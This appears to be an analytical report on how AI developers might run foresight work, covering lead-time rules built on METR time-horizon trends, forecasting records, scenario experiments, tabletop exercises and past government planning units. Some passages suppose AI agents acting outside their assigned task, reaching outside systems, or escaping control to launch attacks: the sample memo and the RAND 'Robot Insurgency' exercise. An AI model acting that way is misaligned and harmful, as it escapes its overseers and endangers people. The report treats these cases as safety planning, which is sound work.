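How early a trigger must come depends on the speed of the danger and the slowness of the response. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and will reach a dangerous level *D*. At *t* months before that date, it stands at *D* × 2^(−*t*/*d*), because it has *t*/*d* doublings still to go. A response that takes *L* months must therefore begin when the capability is at

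*D* × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

A small unit can try this on METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later gave shorter doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

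Now invent a danger level of 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, and a safeguard that takes 12 months to build.

| Doubling time | Share of the danger level at which work must begin | Task length at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 30% | 49 hours |
| 4 months | 12.5% (one eighth) | 20 hours |
| 89 days | About 6% | 9 hours |

A company that relies on a seven-month doubling time will wait until models can complete 49-hour tasks before starting a job that takes twelve months. If the true doubling time is 89 days, it will then have only five months left.

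Two of these starting points are also hard to observe. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. It has since added much longer tasks, but the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. If that second-hand figure is right, frontier models have passed the 9-hour and 20-hour starting points and are close to the third.

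The level of the time horizon matters as much as its doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that error would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by nearly five months. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

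Horizons also vary by subject. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen than for software work. A trigger for hacking should therefore use hacking tasks. Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest that the tidy tasks in such tests overstate progress on ordinary work.

The pace can also change while engineers are building the safeguard. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, Infobae reports. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version. Suppose a company starts building a safeguard that takes 12 months when its models are at 20 hours, expecting that figure to double every four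 months, but the doubling time falls to two months halfway through. The models reach 160 hours after nine months, three months before the safeguard is ready.

Measurement takes time too, and METR's chart covers public models, while companies may be using stronger ones internally. If the published figure trails the best internal model by three months, the company should add three months to *L*. With a four-month doubling time, that moves the starting point from 20 hours to 12.

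With errors this large, the rule cannot give a company a precise start date, but it can still help divide the work into stages. Design and recruitment are cheap, so they can start on the date implied by the fastest plausible trend, while expensive construction waits for a later trigger. The rule also assumes smooth growth, so it would fail if capability jumped suddenly.

### From the cycle to a one-page memo

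The imagined unit judges that its test environments might not contain an agent that can complete 16-hour security tasks half the time. Proper isolation will take six months to build. In METR's January 2026 table, the best model had a time horizon of about 5.3 hours, measured mostly on software tasks, so it is only a rough proxy for hacking ability. By the lead-time rule, work should start when the horizon reaches 5.7 hours if it doubles every four months, or 3.9 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Because 5.3 hours is close to the first threshold and past the second, the unit recommends starting at once.

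| Memo, January 2026 | Agents acting outside their assigned task in internal tests |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Approve six engineers for six months to isolate all tests that use tools. Finish the list of such tests by 15 February. |
| Why now | Isolation helps in all four scenarios. Under the two faster trends, the time to start is this month or already past. |
| Indicator | Confirmed attempts to reach a system outside the assigned task, reported weekly with the number of tests checked |
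| First trigger and response | One confirmed attempt: monitor every test that uses tools within 14 days |
| Second trigger and response | Any contact with another organisation's systems: stop all such tests within 30 minutes and warn that organisation the same day |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure. The engineer on duty may stop tests without asking. |
| What would change this advice | No attempts in 10,000 checked tests across two new models: go back to monitoring a sample |
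| Next review | 30 April, or the next major model if it comes sooner |

The owner of the response is a manager with engineers and a budget, because an advisory unit could not carry it out. That manager should take part in the stress test and agree to the triggers before the memo circulates. GO-Science finds that foresight influences decisions mainly by involving decision-makers in the process, and much less through a finished report.

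The memo leaves out most of the unit's work. An executive doesn't need to read four scenarios to approve six engineers, but the unit should keep the scenarios so that a later reader can see which assumption failed.

### What five to thirty people can cover

Buhl's proposal for an AI scenario team describes a pilot in which two people would spend a month on one scenario, at a cost of about $16,000 in salaries. At that rate, a unit of five could study 30 scenarios a year if it did nothing else. But it also has to maintain indicators, revise old work and persuade busy managers, so three or four active risks is more realistic. A unit of thirty could employ specialists in biology, security, economics and law and follow more risks, though it would still depend on other teams for test results.

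Neither unit should try to watch live systems. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five full-time staff, which would occupy the entire smaller unit.

Much of a small unit's work is therefore choosing questions. MIRI's agenda marks about 40% of its 400 questions as especially important, but 160 or so is still far too many for a small unit. It also labels the questions best suited to government or to AI developers, and those that nobody can usefully tackle yet. A foresight unit can narrow the list further by keeping a question only if the answer could change a decision, the response would be slow, and no other team is already working on it. GO-Science suggests asking senior people what they would want to learn from a time-traveller who knew how things turned out. Their answers are a good guide to which findings they would use, but probably won't reveal much about what they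 have overlooked.

Buhl gives reasons not to set up such a team. The best candidates might do more good in direct policy work, and others may already have found most of the useful insights. GO-Science says horizon scanning doesn't require a dedicated team, since people can do it alongside their normal jobs. A company could run Buhl's one-month pilot before hiring anyone.

### What AI tools may add

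Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools that could help a small staff do more. A forecasting tool would turn a vague question into several that people can later check, look up how often similar events have happened, search for recent news and estimate a probability. A scenario tool would have AI models play the main actors while another model, the "game master", determined the results of their choices. It would run the story hundreds of times and look for points where a small change altered the outcome. The third tool would use public information to suggest the likely motives behind a company's or government's actions.

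Forethought thinks that basic versions of the forecasting and scenario tools are already feasible. Events eventually settle forecasts, so developers can score a forecasting tool and improve it. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Any bias in the game master also affects every run, so 500 simulations by one model are closer to one opinion repeated with variations than to 500 independent judgements.

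Models are also weak at deciding which risks to study, the part of foresight that is hardest to staff. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, a closely related task, and its employees judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Reading is a safer use of models, and GO-Science already mentions AI systems that gather material for horizon scanning. With such help, five people could follow sources in many languages and still choose what goes into the scenarios.

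The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) calls for training, safe spaces to experiment and shared standards in foresight teams that use AI. If an AI developer uses its own model to search test records for agents that went astray, people should also read some of the records without the model's help, because it may share the faults it is looking for.

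## Do forecasts, scenarios and exercises improve decisions?

The imagined memo about isolating test environments was based on a trend forecast, four scenarios and an exercise in which staff tried out their plans. Researchers have studied all three methods, but mostly one at a time, and they have usually measured outcomes that are easier to assess than the quality of a decision. The evidence is best for forecasting because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened.

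### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves ("foxes") did better than those who applied one big theory ("hedgehogs").

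Tournaments usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research, ran a forecasting tournament of about 500 questions on world events, most less than a year ahead. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole year. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project also grouped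 the top 2% of forecasters together as "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that rank from one year to the next.

Because the tournament assigned volunteers to the tutorial and teams at random, it provides the best available evidence that simple measures can improve foresight. A foresight unit could copy both within a week. But the tournament measured only the accuracy of forecasts, and the volunteers didn't have to make decisions based on them, so it doesn't show whether better forecasts would change a government's choices.

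Accuracy also falls as the horizon lengthens. In Tetlock's early study, it declined towards chance about five years out. Skill offset some of this decline in the tournament, where superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. A foresight unit that looks one to three years ahead is working mostly beyond the horizons tested in the tournament.

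Forecast accuracy falls faster over time for some subjects than others. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster for the forecasts about borders.

Forecasts of severe harms are harder to score because such harms are rare. Suppose the true chance of some kind of incident is 3% a year, and one unit estimates 3% while another estimates 1%. The second estimate is too low by a factor of three, but its Brier score is worse by only 0.0004 on average. The two units would have to answer about 1,200 independent questions like this before the more accurate one had a 98% chance of the better score. No unit will ever have such a record on catastrophes. A unit can score its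 ordinary forecasts, but a good record on those is little evidence that its forecasts of catastrophes are accurate.

### The record of AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The outcomes of 38 are now known. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the results AI systems later achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

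Those four results should probably count as one failure rather than four, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve. A forecaster who got that wrong would miss all four.

The same people overestimated climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency to be optimistic about their own field.

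Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. Many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored the algorithms. Still, a foresight unit should probably start from the trend and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

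FRI also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views about catastrophic risks this century. A company can't decide whose long-range warnings to trust by checking who was most accurate on last year's questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey that asked them about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

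That is probably right, but this miss is smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out under the post that the test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The median expert's 14% forecast corresponds to about two. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that by spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040, but FRI won't know for years whether it raised them enough.

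The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, mostly overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The table lists some of the scenario's predictions alongside other AI forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
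| *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Progress too fast |
| Survey of AI forecasters: same test, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Progress too fast |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Growth slightly too slow |
| Same survey: AI companies' combined revenue in 2025 | About half the true figure | About twice the forecast | Growth too slow |
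| *AI 2027*: OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Growth too fast |
| *AI 2027*: lead of the top US company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months | Lead too large |
| FRI panel: hard programming problems solved in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Progress too slow |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the survey in the table. Respondents overestimated how well models would do on SWE-bench, a software test, and underestimated AI companies' sales. A unit that raised all its forecasts on the assumption that experts underestimate AI would have made its SWE-bench forecasts worse.

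The 65% also depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative about the pace of AI.

When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it found progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as its working figure. It had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the scenario had done badly, so some of the rise may come from the change in method. The project also admitted clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted it would, and a survey measure of public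 attention to AI had barely moved.

Forecasters rarely publish their errors like this, and the spreadsheets let other people redo the calculations. But the forecasters are still assessing their own forecasts. The remaining uncertainty is also large enough to affect a decision. If the scenario places a danger 24 months away, the danger would arrive after about 27 months at 90% of the predicted pace, and after about 37 months at 65%. That ten-month difference is most of the time needed to build the twelve-month safeguard discussed earlier.

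The State of AI Report, an annual review, also grades its own forecasts. Of the 69 from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The 48% hit rate is a poor measure of skill because the tally gives no probabilities, and anyone could reach 95% by predicting only events that were almost certain to happen.

### Experiments on scenarios

Researchers study how scenarios affect the people who use them, because scenarios aren't meant to predict what will happen. One harmful effect is that people find a detailed scenario more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

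Adding events to a scenario can make it seem more likely, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1982 with 115 people at a conference of professional forecasters. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended whenever both events happen.

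Tetlock found the same problem when he had experts work through scenarios, such as possible futures for Canada. As they saw how each outcome could happen, they rated it more likely, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The open-minded foxes, who were his better forecasters, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs.

People who write detailed scenarios know about the problem. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes a trade-off between likelihood and detail. His team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were worth working out even if each was unlikely. For example, a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. I suspect that many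 readers misread such a story as more likely than not.

Scenarios can also improve judgement. In a 2013 experiment, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with conventional planning tools. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses, and led to better decisions on their measure of quality. This is one of the few controlled tests of whether scenarios help people decide, but it used a made-up business case, so it can't show whether a real company would have fared better.

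Other experiments had mixed results. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios, which is an improvement because people are usually overconfident. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that using scenarios did not, on the whole, make practitioners less confident when judging long-range investments. The practitioners changed their minds about an investment according to how well it did in the scenario they had just used, and after using several scenarios they leaned towards more flexible options.

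That last result supports using scenarios as the imagined developer did, to find actions that would work in several futures, but it doesn't support using them as a source of probabilities. A unit can reduce the risk by collecting everyone's probabilities before it writes the scenarios and checking that the figures for rival outcomes sum to 100%.

### Do companies with foresight perform better?

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) tried to measure the effect of foresight on whole companies. In 2008, they compared how much foresight each large firm in their study needed, given its industry, with how developed its foresight practices were. By 2015, firms whose practices had matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200% more.

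The seven-year gap is a strength because the researchers measured foresight before they knew the results, but it doesn't show that foresight caused the success. A well-run firm is likely to have good foresight practices as well as good accountants, engineers and managers. A profitable firm can afford a foresight team, and firms that were ahead in 2008 may simply have stayed ahead. With a few dozen firms, a handful of exceptional ones can also shift the averages a lot. The size of the effect makes me more doubtful, since it would be odd if a few planners could triple a large company's growth in value.

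A company with many divisions could run a better test by offering foresight support to a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the two groups' later decisions. An AI developer with a single frontier model could not do this, because it has only one set of major decisions to make.

### Exercises with officials

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis and discuss what they would do. Rich Girven reports that RAND's AI exercises include 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. He says their aim is preparedness and that they don't claim to predict events.

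*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency". The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and are spreading worldwide. Each run takes two hours and requires no preparation.

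Players in every run wanted above all to know whether China or AI agents were behind the attack, because the two cases called for conflicting responses. If it was China, they wanted to deter it, but if it was AI agents, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They also looked for actions that made sense either way, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the agents might have compromised.

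Attribution predictably dominated the discussion, because the designers had withheld the culprit's identity and told the players to respond anyway. The list of actions that work whoever is responsible is a more useful result, since a government can start on them now.

Only 17 of the 50 players across the four groups were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official and nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted a mixture of people, which is sensible for gathering ideas, but the behavior of such a group is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

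*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' government had backed FlowGPT's developer. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

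The officials spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model. These difficulties support the advice to settle triggers and responses before an indicator changes. Both problems recurred in three governments, so they are less likely to be peculiar to one group, although all three groups played the same scenario.

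*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's largest published set of exercises, ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and a pandemic follows. Ten runs are enough to distinguish common reactions from those peculiar to one group, but they can't correct an error in the scenario.

Intelligence Rising covers a longer period than RAND's two-hour crises. Players represent governments, including the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, racing to build radically transformative AI. Facilitators ran 43 games in just under four years from September 2020. Players often negotiated international agreements that later came under strain. Races between players made the simulated world less stable, and theft through weak cybersecurity changed who was ahead.

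The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page invites groups to play a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* itself drew on about 25 exercises held while it was being written, so a session that ends the same way is weak evidence for the scenario. The outcome also depends a lot on who plays. After one recent session, a participant thought the player for China could have been much bolder, which might have changed the ending.

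Players know that nobody will die or lose an election, and a two-hour game leaves out tired staff, rivalries and leaks to the press. People who accept an invitation to an AI crisis game probably worry about AI more than the average minister does.

Some experimental evidence favours games, however. Kesten Green (2002) disguised six real conflicts and asked different groups to predict what the parties had decided. People using their own judgement were right 28% of the time and game theorists 37%. When volunteers, many of them students, acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Playing a part seems to reveal pressures that are hard to see from outside. But Green's conflicts had already happened and had a short list of possible outcomes, while the designers of an AI crisis exercise must invent the technology, the actors and the choices.

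### Exercise Cygnus

An exercise can reveal weaknesses without leading to much change. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic with around 950 people from ministries, the health service and local government. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were insufficient for such a pandemic and listed 22 lessons.

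Covid-19 arrived just over three years later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) found that the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020. Officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to more urgent preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The planners had also concentrated on influenza, although a smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, had involved a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine.

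It is hard to know how many lives the other 14 lessons would have saved, since many concerned influenza plans that fitted Covid-19 badly. It is much clearer that the government failed to act on its own findings. The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also wanted the government to publish the findings of civil emergency exercises within three months and an action plan within six, which would let outsiders notice when the work stops.

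A foresight unit in an AI company would face the same competition for staff, from a product launch rather than Brexit. Each lesson from its exercises needs an owner, a deadline and someone outside the owner's team to check that it has been acted on.

### A fire drill for an intelligence explosion

In May, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its unit for studying AI's effects on society. One question on the agenda is how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The institute wants a tabletop exercise that "actually tests the decision-making of lab leadership, boards, and governments."

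Jack Clark, who heads the institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that there was a more than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Axios took the fire-drill question as a sign that the company doesn't think the problem is decades away, but also called the agenda a "positioning play". Both readings seem fair. The agenda gives no date or organiser for a drill, and publishing a question requires very little of a company.

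RAND's exercises cover only the government's part. Smith and colleagues, for example, drew their players from officials and analysts, and nobody played a company's board deciding whether to stop its most valuable project. That decision would be the hardest to simulate, because people playing directors don't lose any money.

A drill can also test things that discussion cannot. In a fire drill, people leave the building and someone times them. Similarly, an AI developer could trigger a false alarm on a harmless training run, without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long they take to stop the run. An unannounced test in August 2026 might have shown OpenAI how slow it was to stop a run, a month before a research model reached the internet.

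## What did earlier government planning units achieve?

A drill can show how quickly people stop a training run, but most of a foresight unit's advice concerns choices that take months or years. Finding out whether leaders follow such advice requires looking at units that lasted long enough to give a lot of it. The State Department's Policy Planning Staff, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment each lasted more than twenty years. All three could only advise, so their influence depended on whether leaders chose to follow the advice.

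### The Policy Planning Staff

On 28 April 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall returned from talks in Moscow convinced that the Soviet Union wanted Western Europe to break down. The next day he told George Kennan, a diplomat who had served in Moscow, to set up a planning unit, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004).

Marshall's advice was "Avoid trivia." Dean Acheson, his deputy at the time, explained more fully in his memoirs that planners should look ahead, though "not into the distant future", to see what officials in the middle of a crisis could not, and should keep reappraising existing policies. *The Challenging Future of Strategic Planning in Foreign Policy* (Drezner, 2009), the introduction to a collection by scholars and former planners called *Avoiding Trivia*, uses Acheson's account as its definition of strategic planning.

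Marshall offered American aid to Europe in a speech on 5 June, 37 days after he gave Kennan the job. The Marshall Plan is the staff's most celebrated success, but it required little long-range foresight because Europe was already short of food, coal and dollars. Kennan's small staff worked on the form the aid should take and proposed that the Europeans draw up the programme themselves. Others pressed for aid in the same weeks, notably William Clayton, who ran the department's economic work.

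In a Wilson Center volume, Jon Finer, a later head of the staff, credits Kennan with knowing how to use government to turn an insight into a programme worth $100 billion in today's money. That skill may have mattered more than any foresight. Kennan was also the only official in the department with unrestricted access to Marshall's office.

Kennan lost that advantage when Acheson became secretary in 1949 and treated him as one adviser among several. According to the Foreign Service Journal, Kennan thought a secretary should take an expert's recommendations as a patient takes a doctor's prescription. That November he wrote in his diary that the staff had "simply been a failure", and he stepped down as director at the end of the year. He blamed the bureaus that ran day-to-day policy for refusing to accept interference from anyone outside the chain of command.

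Kennan was disappointed when he wrote that, but the staff regained its influence under his successor, Paul Nitze, who had Acheson's confidence. It went on to help shape nuclear policy and strategy in the Korean War. Since the office and the secretary were the same under both directors, the director's relationship with the secretary probably mattered more than the staff's formal place in the department.

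Drezner finds the same pattern over a longer period. Historians usually credit five directors with making a difference, and each had the trust of a secretary whom the president trusted. Other directors were just as able but worked for secretaries with weaker ties to the White House. The evidence is partly circular, since a director who serves a powerful secretary is more likely to be remembered. Still, it suggests a risk for a team like OpenAI's Strategic Futures, which reports to the Chief Strategy Officer. Its influence on the chief executive depends on both the officer's trust in the team and the chief executive's trust in the officer.

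Later secretaries gave the staff other duties, including speechwriting, contact with outside experts and some operational work. Richard Haass, director from 2001 to 2003, also ran American policy on the Northern Ireland peace process. His staff wrote the first draft of the 2002 National Security Strategy, but the White House's National Security Council then took control of it.

*Eye to the Future* (Fontaine and Burton, 2010) describes why this drift is hard to stop. The staff must look beyond immediate problems, but nobody will use its analysis unless it bears on what the department's leaders are deciding today. Speechwriting gives the staff one connection to those decisions, because a secretary has to settle on a policy before announcing it, but it also takes time away from studying the next decade.

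The staff still exists, and Banks (2026), who served on it for three years under two administrations, reports in *Avoid Trivia* that Marshall's advice and the value he placed on dissent remain central to its mission. Everyday duties such as speechwriting may even have helped it survive, because they give a secretary a reason to keep the staff when nobody wants long-range advice.

### The Office of Net Assessment

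The Pentagon's unit, the Office of Net Assessment, was much less involved in daily business. Andrew Marshall, no relation of the secretary of state, led it from 1973 until January 2015, under eight presidents. He advised the secretary and deputy secretary of defense directly. His office had about a dozen staff and spent roughly $20 million a year on research, much of it done by outside contractors. Its classified studies looked 20 to 30 years ahead, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025).

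A net assessment compares one's own side with a rival. Intelligence agencies mostly study the rival and military services mostly study themselves, so a defense secretary can read good reports from both without learning which side is gaining. The office's directive required it to compare the standing, trends and future prospects of American military power with those of other countries, and to identify threats or opportunities early.

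An analyst starts with one area of competition, such as bombers against air defences, and describes how many aircraft and missiles each side has, how well it trains, what it can afford and what it fears. The analyst then follows the trends over many years and looks for asymmetries, where the same effort costs one side much more than the other. If a billion dollars' worth of bombers forces a rival to spend three billion on air defence, the bombers may be worth buying even if they never fly a mission.

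In an April 2025 article defending the office, Krepinevich, who once worked there, gives a real example of this. He claims that one of its assessments helped revive the B-1 bomber, which drove up Soviet spending on air defence. The office may well have supplied the argument, but the Air Force had always wanted the aircraft, and even before Ronald Reagan won the presidency and brought it back, he had criticised his predecessor for cancelling it.

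Andrew Marshall wanted his office to diagnose problems and leave the secretary to decide what to do about them. An office that recommends a weapon has to keep defending it, and rival services soon treat its analysis as lobbying. But a busy secretary may read a diagnosis, agree with it and do nothing. The B-1 also shows that a diagnosis can come close to a recommendation, since a finding that bombers impose high costs on the enemy is nearly advice to buy them.

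Net assessment would suit some AI risks. A release team tests how well a model can hack, while a net assessment would compare how much attackers and defenders gain from it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published software flaw and companies need 20 days to fix it. If a model cuts the attackers' time to three days and leaves the companies' time unchanged, most companies are exposed for more than two weeks. A test of the model alone would not reveal this exposure. Net assessment could do harm if a developer used it mainly to compare itself with other developers, since a finding that a competitor is catching up is an argument for releasing sooner.

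The office's admirers say that it foresaw the military challenge from China decades early. Many of them had worked for it or been paid by it. Krepinevich used to work there, and *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025), which mentions the office's "legendary status", comes from The Dupuy Institute, a contractor that wrote studies for it. These admirers know the office's work better than most people, but they also have reasons to judge it favorably.

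Other accounts are less favorable. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), carrying a New York Times report, calls Marshall's approach "somewhat mysterious" and finds that his influence depended on each secretary's priorities and on how well the two got on. Donald Rumsfeld relied on him heavily in the early 2000s. Lubin (2025) reported in The Independent that Senator Charles Grassley attacked the office's record and spending, while Senator Jack Reed defended it. Outsiders can't settle the argument because the main assessments are secret. That secrecy allowed the office to tell a secretary unwelcome things about American forces, but it also meant that almost nobody could check how often the office was wrong.

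In a memo on 13 March 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. He reassigned its staff, cancelled its contracts and asked for a plan to rebuild it. A spokesman said a new version would focus on "pressing national security challenges", which sounds like the daily business the office had avoided. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, saw the motives as partly political and warned that the closure would weaken American analysis of China.

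The office seems to have come back in a smaller form. The *Office of Net Assessment* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki cites an October 2025 Washington Post report that Hegseth had restored it at a lower rank, and adds that its budget shrank. A June list of senior posts from the Department of Defense (2026) still lists the directorship as disestablished and mentions no revival. The two sources can both be right, because that part of the list also includes posts that were only lowered in rank. It is much less clear whether the new office has any of the old one's access to the secretary.

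In autumn 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the future of war led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, according to Vesti.bg's *Мъск поема ключова роля в Пентагона след рязък завой на Хегсет*, which relays a Politico report. Musk and Luckey may know more about drones and satellites than Marshall's staff did, but they own companies that sell to the Pentagon and stand to profit from some of the study's conclusions.

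### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch and of companies with something to sell, so in 1972 it passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, decided which studies the office would begin.

The Office of Technology Assessment was much larger than the other two units, with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year in its last years. For each major study, it assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups to comment on drafts. The finished report described several options and their likely consequences but usually didn't recommend one, which helped members of both parties use it. The office published around 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. The reports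 were public, so opponents could challenge their reasoning and later readers could check it.

Because of all this review, a full assessment often took well over a year, and members of Congress complained that reports arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. The complaint was fair for some bills, but a late report could still inform later legislation. In 1983 the office reviewed the evidence on polygraphs, or lie detectors, and found little scientific support for using them to screen employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban, so the report was only partly responsible for it.

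Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, having promised to cut Congress's own costs. They considered the Office of Technology Assessment wasteful, and some thought it hostile to their party, partly because its reports in the 1980s had cast doubt on Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress ended its funding in 1995. The office's balanced board had protected it from open bias but had not given enough members a reason to defend it. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions quickly, survived the same cuts.

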